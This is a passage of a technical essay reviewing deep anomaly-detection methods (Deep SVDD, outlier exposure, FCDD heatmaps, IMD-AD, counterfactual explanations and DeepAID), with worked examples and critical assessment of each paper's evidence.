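If the small weights discarded the decisive information, similarity after weighting should work much worse than similarity before it. This was true for ResNet-50, the oldest of the three networks, but the results were nearly the same on the other two. For Hiera-H, most of the improvement over the maximum logit came from the weighted activations, which add up to the logit. Their pattern evidently contains information that their sum loses. An unknown object might reach a logit of 10 through two very strong features instead of five moderate ones, and a comparison with the class average would reveal this without recovering any suppressed feature. The test is imperfect because the versions with only one kind of similarity also used it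 to choose the class, while the full method chose the class by its logit.

COSTARR therefore narrows the Familiarity Hypothesis more than it contradicts it. Rabinowitz and colleagues agree with the hypothesis about what the maximum logit responds to. But their results show that the same networks contain evidence of novelty that the maximum logit misses, so the limitation lies partly in the score.

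### Whether a classifier's outputs can answer the question

Li and colleagues argue that no such adjustment can solve the problem. A detector should determine whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Embedding-based methods instead measure how far the input's features are from those seen in training, and logit-based methods measure how uncertain the classifier is about which known label to assign. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an airplane a dog with high confidence if the airplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

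To demonstrate this, they trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The embeddings of dogs almost completely overlapped those of cats, because nothing in the task required the network to separate the two. The Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.537. They also tested 14 models trained on ImageNet with several scores based on logits, including the maximum logit. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal images, the detectors missed more than 60% of anomalies on average.

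Detectors can also mistake known objects for novel ones. Many ImageNet photographs show objects of several known classes, and classifiers are less certain about these images. The AUROC for separating them from novel categories was only about 0.6. The Familiarity Hypothesis doesn't obviously predict this, since such photographs contain plenty of familiar features. Part of the effect occurs because the correct labels must share the softmax probability. Objects also tend to be smaller when they share a photograph, and Rabinowitz and colleagues note that smaller objects often have smaller logits.

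Li and colleagues then tested how well anomalies could be detected from the embeddings at best. They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of both normal images and anomalies, and treated its remaining error as irreducible for any method based on those embeddings. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet data, this error was above 5% for novel categories similar to those in ImageNet. A nonlinear classifier might do better with the same embeddings, so the error is not necessarily irreducible.

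An error of 5% also means that the embeddings contain most of the information needed to recognise these novel categories. This is relevant to the suspicion that familiarity detection is inevitable, but the large network may have seen similar objects during pretraining, so the result doesn't show what a network would learn without them. Even when a network represents novel objects, a detector still has to use the right features, which can't be identified from normal data alone. Li and colleagues found that the directions most useful for detecting novel ImageNet categories made it harder to detect textures and plants.

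Training a network on example anomalies helps only if they resemble the ones it meets later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "other". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "other", but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. This is another reason to ask how much of the benefit of the 80 additional classes in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment came from classes related to the novel ones.

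Dietterich and Guyer also expected only modest gains from ensembles and other ways of measuring uncertainty about a model's weights, as long as the features stay the same. Li and colleagues agree, and add that this uncertainty shrinks as the amount of normal data grows, even though the number of unfamiliar objects in the world does not. In their experiment with one such method, more training data made detection worse.

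Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. But by Bayes' rule, which they cite, this probability depends on how likely the input would be under that other distribution, which is unknown. Any such estimate therefore rests on an assumption about the anomalies, as Zhang and colleagues had already proved for detectors that score one input at a time. Using the maximum logit means assuming that novel objects lack the features of known ones. This score detects missing features rather than novelty itself. The two often coincide, as its AUROC of 0.883 on CIFAR-10 indicates, but not for a new species of a familiar genus, which shares many features with the known species.

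## A one-class network that outputs its own heatmap

A factory that makes only one kind of screw has no object classes for a network to tell apart, so its detector needs a different training task. *Deep One-Class Classification* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2018) proposed training a network to map all normal inputs close to a single point. The method is called Deep SVDD, after support vector data description, an older technique that finds the smallest sphere around most of the data.

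### Deep SVDD and its trivial solution

In the simpler of its two versions, Deep SVDD minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\phi(x_i)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\|W^\ell\|_F^2,$$

where $\phi(x_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th normal input, $c$ is a fixed centre, and the second term keeps the weights $W^\ell$ of each layer small. The anomaly score is the squared distance $\|\phi(x)-c\|^2$. The other version also learns a radius and penalizes only the inputs that fall outside it.

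The idea is that a network can map many different inputs to one point only by picking out features they share, so an input that lacks those features should land elsewhere. As with autoencoders, training does not ensure this.

A network can also reach the centre more easily by ignoring the input. Suppose a network has a single unit that outputs $wx+b$, the centre is 1, and the two normal inputs are 2 and 3. With the bias term $b$, the unit can set $w=0$ and $b=1$, which maps every input to the centre. Without $b$, the best weight is $w=0.385$.

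| Input | Score with bias | Score without bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2, normal | 0 | 0.053 |
| 3, normal | 0 | 0.024 |
| 10, abnormal | 0 | 8.1 |

The unit with a bias has a perfect training loss but is useless as a detector. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse" and prove that three design choices allow it. If training can move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero and place the centre at its constant output. If any hidden layer has bias terms, the network can use them to output the centre for every input. Units with bounded outputs, such as sigmoids, can saturate at the same value for every input and so act as a bias for the next layer. Deep SVDD therefore fixes the centre at the network's average output before one-class training begins, and uses ReLU-type units without biases.

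The proofs show that these choices permit collapse, but not that avoiding them prevents it. If every normal photograph has the same white corner, a unit whose output depends only on that corner gives the same value for all of them, and later layers can map that value to the centre. Any anomaly with the same white corner would then score 0.

Removing the biases may also make the features worse, according to *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). One of the paper's remedies for mode collapse keeps the biases and adds a second task, in which the network must learn randomly assigned labels for the training inputs. It can't do that if every input has the same embedding.

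Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by treating one class of a dataset as normal and the other nine as anomalies. Averaged over the ten choices of normal class, its AUROC on MNIST was 0.948, against 0.869 for kernel density estimation. On CIFAR-10 the two methods practically tied, at 0.648 and 0.649. Kernel density estimation did better on trucks, deer and frogs. Ruff and colleagues point out that the truck photographs mostly show street below and sky above, and that the deer and frog photographs have similar colours overall. A detector can therefore do well on these classes without representing the object.

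### Unrelated images as stand-in anomalies

In outlier exposure, the network trains on normal images and on images from an unrelated collection, which stand in for the unknown anomalies. It learns to push the unrelated images away from the normal ones. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) had already extended Deep SVDD to labelled anomalies. Its method does not group the anomalies into a cluster, because they need not resemble each other.

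Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, derive a similar loss from ordinary classification. A standard classifier separates normal from abnormal embeddings with a flat boundary, so the normal side extends forever. They instead set the probability that an embedding $z$ is normal to $\exp(-\|z\|^2)$, which is high only near the origin. For an image at squared distance $d$ from the origin, the usual classification loss then becomes

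$$d\ \text{ if the image is normal,}\qquad -\log\left(1-e^{-d}\right)\ \text{ if it is an outlier.}$$

The loss for an outlier is 2.35 at $d=0.1$, 0.46 at $d=1$ and 0.007 at $d=5$. It is infinite if the network maps everything to the centre. When half the images are outliers, the best constant output has a loss of 0.69 per image, the same as guessing. Collapse therefore no longer gives a low loss, and the network can have bias terms again.

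The improvement is large. With outlier exposure, this "hypersphere classifier" averages 0.96 on CIFAR-10.

Outlier exposure also changes which features the network learns. Training on normal data alone favors any feature that normal images share, while training with outliers favors only features that separate the normal images from those particular outliers. If the acorns and the outliers are all sharp photographs, for example, training does not push the network to represent sharpness, so a badly blurred acorn may pass as normal.

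Liznerski and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier needed only 256 random outliers to beat the best previous method on an ImageNet benchmark. A single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 0.793. The anomalies in this benchmark are ordinary photographs, so random photographs represent them well. Random photographs were not very informative about the defects in MVTec AD. One-class losses beat ordinary classifiers when there were fewer than 32 outliers or the outliers were uninformative, which suggests that the compact normal region makes the detector less dependent on the choice of outliers.

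### From a single vector to a grid

A Deep SVDD network reduces the image to one vector, and that vector's distance from the centre doesn't show which part of the image is abnormal. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* changes the network to output a coarse heatmap, so it doesn't need an attribution method after training. The resulting detector is called Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD).

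FCDD uses only convolutional and pooling layers, without the fully connected layers that end most image networks and mix all positions. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and writes each result at the matching position in its output. A pooling layer summarizes small blocks of neighbouring values, which makes the output coarser but keeps its spatial order. A value in the lower left corner of the final output therefore depends only on pixels in the lower left of the image.

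The version for factory products turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a grid of 28 × 28 numbers. Each number depends on a window of at most 62 × 62 pixels, called its receptive field, and the windows of neighbouring cells are 8 pixels apart. The network converts each output $\phi_k(x)$ into a non-negative amount of heat:

$$A_k(x)=\sqrt{\phi_k(x)^2+1}-1$$

This function grows roughly quadratically near zero and roughly linearly further out, so an output of 0.1 gives 0.005 and an output of 10 gives 9.05. Extreme values therefore count for less than if the outputs were simply squared.

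Let $a(x)$ be the average of $A_k(x)$ over the 784 cells. The training loss is the one above with $a$ in place of $d$:

$$a(x)\ \text{ if the image is normal,}\qquad -\log\left(1-e^{-a(x)}\right)\ \text{ if it is an outlier.}$$

The anomaly score is the sum of all the cells. The restricted design reduces accuracy only slightly. FCDD averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on 30 ImageNet classes, while hypersphere classifiers with unrestricted networks reached 0.96 and 0.97.

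The heatmaps also suggest what FCDD learned from its outliers. A detector trained with acorns as normal data gave little heat to green and brown areas and a lot to a red barn and white snow, so colour evidently mattered. Other cues mattered too, because a green caterpillar got a lot of heat and an acorn on a red background got little. With airplanes as normal data, training on more outliers moved the heat towards the main object, such as a bird or a ship. These observations come from a handful of example images.

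### Upsampling the grid

To compare the heat with individual pixels, FCDD has to enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph. A network could learn to do this from marked defects, but these are usually unavailable. FCDD instead replaces each cell with a Gaussian blob centred on the middle $\mu_k$ of its window and adds the blobs up. The heat at pixel $p$ is

$$A'_p(x)=\sum_k A_k(x)\,\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{\|p-\mu_k\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

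The justification is an earlier finding that pixels near the middle of a window usually influence the output most, and that influence falls off roughly like a Gaussian with distance from the middle. Each blob sums to 1 before it is cut off at the edges of the window and the image, so the full-size map sums to nearly the anomaly score.

The choice of width $\sigma$ doesn't affect the anomaly score, but it does affect how well the heat matches the defects. The usual measure of this match is pixel AUROC, the probability that a random defect pixel gets more heat than a random normal one. On MVTec AD, pixel AUROC rose from 0.857 with $\sigma=4$ to 0.922 with $\sigma=14$, and the main experiments used $\sigma=12$.

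### Finding defects in MVTec AD

Photographs of everyday objects are poor substitutes for images of scratches and dents, so FCDD was trained on artificial defects made by adding coloured blobs, called "confetti noise", to normal product photographs. It used a network pretrained on ImageNet, with the first ten layers frozen and new convolutional layers trained on top.

FCDD reached an average pixel AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 for the best of eight earlier methods. That lead depends on the upsampling, since FCDD would have scored 0.884 with $\sigma=6$. These scores measure how well the heatmaps locate defects. The paper gives no AUROC for whole images on MVTec AD, so it doesn't show how well FCDD separates defective products from good ones.

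In a second experiment, the training set also included one real defective image per defect type, or three to eight images per category. The developers also supplied the pixel-by-pixel marks and applied the loss to individual pixels, lowering the heat on normal ones and raising it on defects. The average rose to 0.96.

| Category | Pixel AUROC, artificial defects only | With 3 to 8 marked defects |
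|---|---|---|
| Pill | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Screw | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Tile | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Transistor | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Bottle | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The gain was largest on pills, where confetti had worked worst. But the added images covered every type of defect in the test set, so the experiment doesn't show how well a few marked defects help the network detect types missing from its training images. It also introduced real defects and pixel marks together, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

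### Horses, watermarks and fences

About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC have a watermark in the lower left corner, and earlier work had found a classifier that recognised horses by it. The FCDD paper adapted this case to test whether a one-class detector would also rely on the watermark, using horses as the anomalies and ImageNet photographs as normal data. If the detector had learned what a horse looks like, its heatmaps should highlight the horses.

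In several photographs, the heat instead fell mostly on the watermark, with little on the rest of the image, including the horse. In others it fell on bars, grids and fences, because many of the horses were jumping over bars or standing in fenced areas. According to the developers, the watermark and the fences separate the two groups of training images well, and the network has no information indicating that these cues would be undesirable in use. They suggest that someone who sees such heatmaps can clean or add to the training data.

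This is better evidence than a heatmap from an attribution method. Clark and colleagues found that such methods put extra heat on a watermark whether or not the classifier had learned to use it. In FCDD, the heat in the corner is part of the anomaly score, and a corner cell can't respond to a horse outside its window, so the watermark raised the scores of these photographs.

It is less clear that the network learned the watermark as a sign of a horse. Any network trained with ImageNet as normal data might give a high score to lettering on a photograph. One could test this by training a second detector on horses without watermarks and showing it the same test images. The paper also doesn't report how many photographs showed the effect, or how the scores and the AUROC change when the watermark is erased. So it shows that the detector responds to watermarks, but not how many of its correct alarms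 depend on them.

The setup is also unusual for anomaly detection, because the network saw labelled horses during training. A detector trained only on normal data could not have learned that watermarks appear with horses. But the same thing could happen with real defects if, for instance, a factory photographed all its example defects on a different table.

### What a built-in heatmap guarantees

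FCDD's grid divides the score exactly and, unlike layer-wise relevance propagation, doesn't require the user to choose any rules. Each cell also has a limited window, so changing pixels outside that window can't change the cell's heat. Neither property explains why a location scored high. A hot cell over the red barn could be a response to the barn's colour, straight edges or texture. Some of the same researchers later used counterfactuals to address this question.

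The location is also only approximate. A scratch near the edge of a window can raise the value of that window's cell, but the upsampling centres the blob on the middle of the window, up to about 30 pixels from the scratch. Around 60 overlapping windows contain any given point, and their blobs add up to a peak in the right place if the windows with the scratch near their middle respond most, though nothing in the loss for whole images requires this.

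The heatmap's accuracy depends heavily on the window size. In a separate test with six networks, the pixel AUROC on MVTec AD fell from 0.88 with windows 53 pixels wide to 0.75 with windows that covered the whole image. Lee got about the same result, 0.760, from a fixed blob in the middle of every image, although the two averages may not be strictly comparable. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the windows to cover the whole image lowered the detection AUROC only from 0.933 to 0.924. A detector can therefore remain nearly as accurate while its heatmap becomes much less informative, even though the map still adds up to the score.

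Summing the cells also lets faint heat across the whole image outweigh a small defect. Suppose each of the 784 cells of a good product has a heat of 0.05, for a total score of about 39. A scratch that raises four cells to 5 adds about 20. A slight change in lighting that adds 0.03 to every cell adds about 24, so a good product in the new light would score higher than the scratched one in the old light. PatchCore avoids this by using only the most anomalous patch.

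For most of the MVTec AD heatmaps in the paper, the developers subtracted each map's own minimum and coloured its hottest 3% of pixels fully red. Viewers might not notice this adjustment, which removes heat that is the same everywhere and gives even a flawless product some red areas. The displayed heatmap shows where an image is most abnormal relative to the rest of itself, but its values no longer add up to the anomaly score.

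### The maximum-margin method of 2026

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, return to a network that outputs a single vector. Their method, IMD-AD, places two spheres around the same centre. Normal training inputs should fall inside the inner sphere, whose squared radius is $\bar R$, and labelled anomalies should fall outside the outer one, whose squared radius is $\bar R+\bar\rho$. Let $d_i$ be the distance of input $i$ from the centre. With $m$ normal inputs and $k$ anomalies, training minimizes

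$$\bar R-\nu\bar\rho+\frac{1}{\nu_1 m}\sum_{\text{normal}}\max\{0,\,d_i^2-\bar R\}+\frac{1}{\nu_2 k}\sum_{\text{anomalies}}\max\{0,\,\bar R+\bar\rho-d_i^2\}$$

plus a penalty on large weights. The first two terms shrink the inner sphere and widen the gap between the spheres, and the sums penalize inputs on the wrong side. The user chooses $\nu$, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$.

Rewarding a wide gap discourages collapse, where the network maps every input to the centre. A collapsed network can't get the loss below 0 in the range of settings the paper allows. With $\nu=0.5$, the loss falls to −2 if the network keeps the normal inputs at the centre but moves the anomalies to a squared distance of 4.

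Deep SVDD fixes its centre before training, whereas IMD-AD learns it as part of the last layer. For an embedding $\phi$ and a centre of length 1,

$$\|\phi-c\|^2-\bar R=\|\phi\|^2+w^\top\phi+b,\qquad w=-2c,\quad b=1-\bar R.$$

For example, last-layer weights of $(-2,0)$ and a bias of 0.75 correspond to a sphere with its centre at $(1,0)$ and a radius of 0.5. An embedding of $(1.3,0)$ gives $1.69-2.6+0.75=-0.16$, so it lies inside. (The formula for the decision threshold, as printed, adds a squared radius to half the difference between two plain radii. With radii of 2 and 3 it gives 4.5 instead of the intended 2.5. This is probably a misprint, and it doesn't affect the AUROC.)

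IMD-AD averaged 0.834 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.648 for Deep SVDD, but the comparison is uneven. The Deep SVDD figures match those from 2018, when the network trained only on normal images. IMD-AD also trained on 10% of the abnormal data, which came from the same nine classes as the test anomalies. With the standard training set, that is 4,500 anomalies for 5,000 normal images, although the paper describes the anomalies as a "small set". FCDD reached 0.95 on the same benchmark using outliers from other classes, though with a different network.

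Yang and colleagues call the method intrinsically interpretable because the last layer's weights give the centre and radius of the sphere. The weights do give both, which follows from expanding a square, but they don't reveal which properties of an image move its embedding towards the centre. The paper supports the claim with plots of embeddings with only two dimensions, in which normal inputs gather inside the inner sphere during training. These plots show that training worked, but not what the network responds to.

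The paper also proves limits on the share of training inputs that fall on the wrong side of each sphere, and these limits held in tests on MNIST. They help a user choose the settings, but they don't show which features the detector uses, since one that responds to dim light could satisfy them as easily as one that responds to bent threads.

The only evidence about image content comes from heatmaps for a detector trained on the digit 0 as normal data. After training, Yang and colleagues computed the heatmaps with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based attribution method that also works on ordinary networks. They observed that the low-scoring digits are closed loops and that many high-scoring ones look like a 1. They didn't compare the heatmaps with known anomalies or alter the highlighted strokes to see whether the score changed.

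The paper's test of the "interpretable" component measured only AUROC. Learning the centre and radius in the last layer improved detection on CIFAR-10, which is a good reason to do it, but the claim that this makes the detector easier to understand remains untested.

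## Explaining an alarm by the nearest input the detector would accept

A counterfactual is a changed version of a flagged input that the detector treats as normal. It shows what would have to change for the detector to accept the input, whereas a heatmap, even one built into the network, shows only where an image is abnormal. If the change is small, the difference between the original and the counterfactual explains the alarm.

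Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to deep detectors for images in *Reimagining Anomalies*, as far as they know for the first time. Suppose a detector gives an image $x$ a score $\phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. A counterfactual $x'$ must score close to 0, and the total change in its pixels, $\|x'-x\|_1$, must stay below some limit.

Counterfactuals can show that a feature is missing. A heatmap can't explain why an entirely black image is abnormal among handwritten digits, but a counterfactual can, because it shows the image with a digit added. One counterfactual might contain a 1 and another a 0, and both would show that the black image lacked a stroke.

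### The green seven

In the main example, the normal data consists of red digits and of ones in any colour. A green seven is abnormal because it is neither red nor a one, and there are two ways to make it normal:

| Image | Red | A one | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green seven | No | No | No |
| Red seven | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green one | No | Yes | Yes |
| Red one | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with an unnecessary change |

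The heatmap for the green seven highlights the horizontal bar that distinguishes it from a one. It doesn't show that a red seven would also be normal. Even if the heatmap highlighted the whole digit, a viewer couldn't tell whether the colour or the shape was wrong, or which colour would be right. Liznerski and colleagues' method instead produces two counterfactuals, one without the bar and one in red.

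The heatmap came from a separate detector, FCDD, which may have relied less on colour than the one the counterfactuals explain, so the example doesn't compare two explanations of the same detector. But no heatmap can show which colour would have been right.

### Training the generator

A neural network called the generator produces the counterfactuals. It takes an image $x$, a target score $\alpha$ and a number $k$, and returns a changed image $x'=G(x,\alpha,k)$. The number $k$ selects one of two ways of changing the image, called "concepts". To explain an anomaly, a user sets $\alpha=0$ and runs the generator once for each $k$. The design builds on DISSECT, an earlier method for classifiers.

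Training combines several losses. The score loss makes the detector's score for the new image match the target:

$$L_\phi=-\alpha\log\phi(x')-(1-\alpha)\log(1-\phi(x'))$$

For a target of 0, the loss is 2.30 if the detector gives the new image a score of 0.9, and 0.11 if it gives 0.1. (The paper's formula lacks the minus signs, so minimizing it as printed would push the score away from the target. This is presumably a misprint.)

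A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator's realism loss falls when the discriminator rates its images as real, which discourages smudges that don't appear in real images.

Two further losses limit the size of the change:

$$L_{rec}=\|x-G(x,\phi(x),k)\|_1,\qquad L_{cyc}=\|x-G(x',\phi(x),k)\|_1$$

The reconstruction loss $L_{rec}$ trains the generator to return an image unchanged if the image already has the target score. The cycle loss $L_{cyc}$ trains it to turn the counterfactual back into the original. In most experiments these two losses had a weight of 100, compared with 1 for the score and realism losses.

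Finally, a third network takes the original and the changed image and predicts which $k$ the generator used. The concept loss is low when the prediction is right. If both values of $k$ turned the green seven into the same red seven, the third network could do no better than chance. The generator therefore has to make the two changes different, for instance by altering the colour for one and the shape for the other.

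None of these losses directly measures the distance between the anomaly and its counterfactual, so the result need not be the nearest acceptable image. Liznerski and colleagues report that the generator sometimes changed both the colour and the digit when changing one would have been enough. The cycle loss also rewards the generator for recovering the original image, but a red seven doesn't show that the digit used to be green. The generator can restore the green only by guessing or by leaving a faint trace of it in the pixels, which people wouldn't notice but the detector might respond to.

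### Tests on digits, photographs and traffic signs

Liznerski and colleagues explained three detectors. They trained an ordinary classifier and a hypersphere classifier with outlier exposure, and Deep SVDD without it. They used MNIST, a version of MNIST with every digit in seven colours, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They tried many choices of normal classes, with four random seeds for each.

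Many of the examples look sensible. With speed limit signs as normal data, the sign for the end of an 80 km/h limit became an 80 km/h limit sign. With ships as normal data, other objects became ships of the same colour, and the two concepts differed mainly in the background. When both eights and nines were normal, some digits became eights and others became nines.

The table gives averages for the coloured digits and for single normal classes of the other two datasets. "Detection" is the detector's ordinary AUROC. "Counterfactuals" is the AUROC for telling counterfactuals from normal test images, which should be close to 0.5 if the detector accepts them. "Retrained" is the AUROC of a new detector trained on counterfactuals instead of normal images. "Distance" compares the images' features in a network trained on ImageNet, where 100% means the counterfactuals are as far from the normal images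 as the real anomalies are.

| Data | Detector | Detection | Counterfactuals | Retrained | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | Classifier | 0.971 | 0.556 | 0.806 | 56% |
| Coloured digits | Hypersphere | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.817 | 95% |
| Coloured digits | Deep SVDD | 0.769 | 0.615 | 0.599 | 83% |
| MNIST | Classifier | 0.977 | 0.720 | 0.913 | 43% |
| MNIST | Hypersphere | 0.976 | 0.808 | 0.856 | 68% |
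| MNIST | Deep SVDD | 0.788 | 0.752 | 0.462 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifier | 0.960 | 0.475 | 0.590 | 116% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hypersphere | 0.959 | 0.499 | 0.548 | 300% |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep SVDD | 0.554 | 0.546 | 0.508 | 116% |

The method works best on the coloured digits. The classifier detects the anomalies, accepts most of their counterfactuals, and can be retrained on them with moderate success. On plain MNIST, many of the counterfactuals still look abnormal to the detector, so they don't meet the definition of a counterfactual. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that there are few normal ways to redraw a given digit, and that the concept loss pushes the generator to produce versions that aren't normal.

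For Deep SVDD on CIFAR-10, the counterfactuals' AUROC of 0.546 doesn't show that the method worked, because the unchanged anomalies already had an AUROC of only 0.554. Liznerski and colleagues explain that when a detector scores an anomaly much like a normal image, the generator gets no training signal to change it. This can't be the whole explanation, because with ones as the normal digit, Deep SVDD separated anomalies from normal images almost perfectly, yet the counterfactuals still had an AUROC of 0.99. The average scores of anomalies and normal images differed by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to rank them correctly but hardly affects the score loss. The generator evidently needs widely separated scores as well as a good ranking.

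### Acceptable to the detector or to people

On CIFAR-10, the hypersphere classifier accepted the counterfactuals as readily as real normal images, but by the distance measure they were three times as far from the normal images as the anomalies were. With cats as normal data, the ordinary classifier gave the counterfactuals lower anomaly scores than real cat photographs about 70% of the time. A new detector trained on these counterfactuals scored only 0.53. The generator had produced images that the detector accepts but that contain little of what makes a cat recognisable.

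This is useful because it shows that the detector accepts some images as cats that don't look much like cats. But it doesn't give a reason for the alarm that a person can understand. A change too faint to see could also meet the formal definition, which requires only a low score and a small difference.

The discriminator rewards realistic images whether or not the realistic details affect the detector's score. When the generator turns a truck into a ship, it may add water because real photographs of ships contain water. A viewer might then conclude that the detector accepts the image partly because of the water, even though the background has no effect on the score.

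To test whether a visible change led the detector to accept the generated input, one can make that change alone and score the result. The coloured digits suit this test well because the dataset contains an exact red copy of every green seven. If the detector accepts the generated red seven but flags the exact copy, something other than the colour was responsible.

Producing two counterfactuals also doesn't mean that the detector uses two concepts. On CIFAR-10, the third network identified the concept correctly for 97% of the Deep SVDD counterfactuals, although that detector performed close to chance. The generator and the third network train together, so the generator can distinguish the concepts by any visible difference that the third network can detect, including one that is irrelevant to the detector. The user also fixes the number of concepts in advance, so two counterfactuals can't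 show a third way to make the image normal.

### A detector that learned to look for blue

Liznerski and colleagues also used counterfactuals to study a biased detector. They trained a classifier to separate red digits and ones from anomalies, but all the anomalies in its training data were blue. Its AUROC on anomalies of all colours was 0.75, compared with 0.98 for a classifier that used outlier exposure.

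The counterfactuals for a blue zero looked roughly normal, but those for a cyan five and a yellow eight didn't. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the classifier had learned to treat blue as abnormal and failed to generalize to other colours. This would explain the results, because the generator can leave a yellow eight unchanged if the detector already accepts it.

However, the generator may have failed for reasons unrelated to the detector. In this method it can be trained on the same data as the detector, and if it was here, the only yellow or cyan digits in its training data were ones. The drop in AUROC is therefore better evidence of the bias than the counterfactuals are. Recolouring a blue five and recording the detector's score for each colour would show the bias without a generator.

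### DeepAID's search for a normal reference

In *DeepAID*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) had already applied a similar idea to detectors of network intrusions and other attacks. They argue that a detector trained only on normal data hasn't learned what an attack is, so an explanation should show why an input doesn't count as normal. For each alarm, DeepAID searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts, called the reference, and reports how the flagged input differs from it. Because it runs a new search each time, it doesn't need to train a generator.

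For an autoencoder with reconstruction error $E$ and threshold $t$, the reference $x^*$ for an anomaly $x$ solves

$$\min_{x^*}\ \|x^*-x\|_2+\lambda\|x^*-x\|_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad E(x^*)<t,\quad x^*\in[0,1]^N.$$

The condition $E(x^*)<t$ serves fidelity by requiring the detector to accept the reference. The distance term $\|x^*-x\|_2$ keeps the reference close to the anomaly, which Han and colleagues call stability. The term $\|x^*-x\|_0$ counts the changed features, and keeping it small leaves an operator only a few to read. The last condition keeps every feature within its valid range, rescaled here to $[0,1]$.

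For example, the linear autoencoder that replaces two measurements with their average has an error of $(x_1-x_2)^2/2$. With a threshold of 0.02, it accepts inputs whose measurements differ by less than 0.2. The input (0.9, 0.1) has an error of 0.32, and three references lie right at the edge of the accepted region:

| Reference | Features changed | Distance from the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 2 | 0.42 |
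| (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.60 |
| (0.9, 0.7) | 1 | 0.60 |

The nearest reference changes both measurements. If the operator wants a reference that changes only one, there are two equally good choices. One suggests that the first measurement is too high, and the other that the second is too low. Each explanation is correct but incomplete, because the detector responds only to the difference between the measurements. DeepAID returns a single reference, so its user wouldn't learn about the other one.

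Counting changed features makes the exact problem very hard to solve, so DeepAID approximates it. It replaces the fidelity condition with a penalty, $\max(0,E(x^*)-(t-\epsilon))$, which is zero once the reference is just inside the accepted region. To keep each feature in range, it writes the feature as $(\tanh u+1)/2$ and searches over $u$, which can take any value. After each round of the search, it keeps the change to the most influential feature and resets the others to their original values. When the operator wants exactly $K$ features, DeepAID keeps the $K$ most important changes at the end and drops the rest, with no guarantee that the detector still accepts the result.

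Han and colleagues adapted the search to three types of data:

- **Tables.** Kitsune computes more than 100 statistics for each network packet and scores them with a group of autoencoders.
- **Sequences.** DeepLog predicts the next entry in a system log and flags entries it considers improbable. DeepAID first determines whether the last entry or an earlier one is responsible. In one sequence it replaced a final "failed to transfer block" with a routine message about a block terminating. In another it replaced the first entry, which recorded an updated block map, with "receiving block".
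- **Graphs.** GLGV looks for unusual logins between computers. DeepAID finds a normal embedding near that of the suspicious login, then searches for a pair of computers whose link has a similar embedding.

### What the fidelity and stability tests measured

To measure fidelity, Han and colleagues replaced the features listed in each explanation and counted how many anomalies the detector then accepted. DeepAID did best, especially with few features. With 10% of the features, it beat the other methods by more than 50%. These included LIME, DeepLIFT and a simple method that used a real training example as the reference.

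This shows that the shortened references usually work, but the test favours DeepAID because it counts the outcome that DeepAID searches for. It also doesn't check whether the references are realistic. For a connection that carried remote commands, DeepAID lowered the average packet length over one period from 90 to 60 and raised the average over a longer period from 90 to 1,000. The search has no equivalent of the discriminator to test whether such values ever occur together in normal traffic. Autoencoders can also reproduce inputs unlike any normal data, so an accepted reference may itself be an anomaly.

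The study measured stability by explaining each anomaly twice and comparing the two lists of important features using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of five with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. DeepAID and DeepLIFT were very stable, while methods based on random sampling did poorly. But by default DeepAID starts every search at the anomaly itself, so a second run is likely to give the same answer. It could return the same reference every time even if another were equally good.

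The tests with altered inputs are more informative. Random noise affected DeepAID's explanations less than those of the other methods. Under an attack designed to mislead the search, the similarity stayed above 0.91 for changes of up to 0.2, and starting the search from a random point near the anomaly made the attack less effective. DeepAID was also at least a hundred times faster than every other method except DeepLIFT.

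### How operators could use the references

One alarm in the study came from an infected device that was scanning its network for other machines. The device sent about 100,000 packets in five seconds, compared with 10,000 in the reference, and its packets were almost identical in length. An expert could recognise a scan from this. Han and colleagues conclude that Kitsune had learned the rules experts would expect, but they knew the correct answer in advance, and a single alarm can't establish a general rule.

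A better example comes from some false alarms in which Kitsune's covariance and correlation features had values around $10^{28}$, while the references had values of 10 or less. A correlation can't exceed 1, so Han and colleagues checked the code and found that it only approximated these features. Calculating them exactly reduced false alarms from 1,556 to 79, while correct alarms fell only from 66,597 to 66,476. The explanation led to a repair that worked, which is stronger evidence than a plausible story about an attack. But the impossible values would also have stood out in the raw data.

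DeepAID can also store an analyst's judgement through an extension called Distiller, which records the changes in an explanation, in order of importance, with a label such as "scanning". When a later alarm has a similar explanation, Distiller suggests the same label. In one test, Distiller learned from examples of five attack types and ten false alarms. With five features per explanation, the combined system's false alarm rate fell from 8.2% to 0%, and the share of attacks it caught rose from 97.6% to 100%. In some other settings, it still had a false alarm rate of up to 2.2%.

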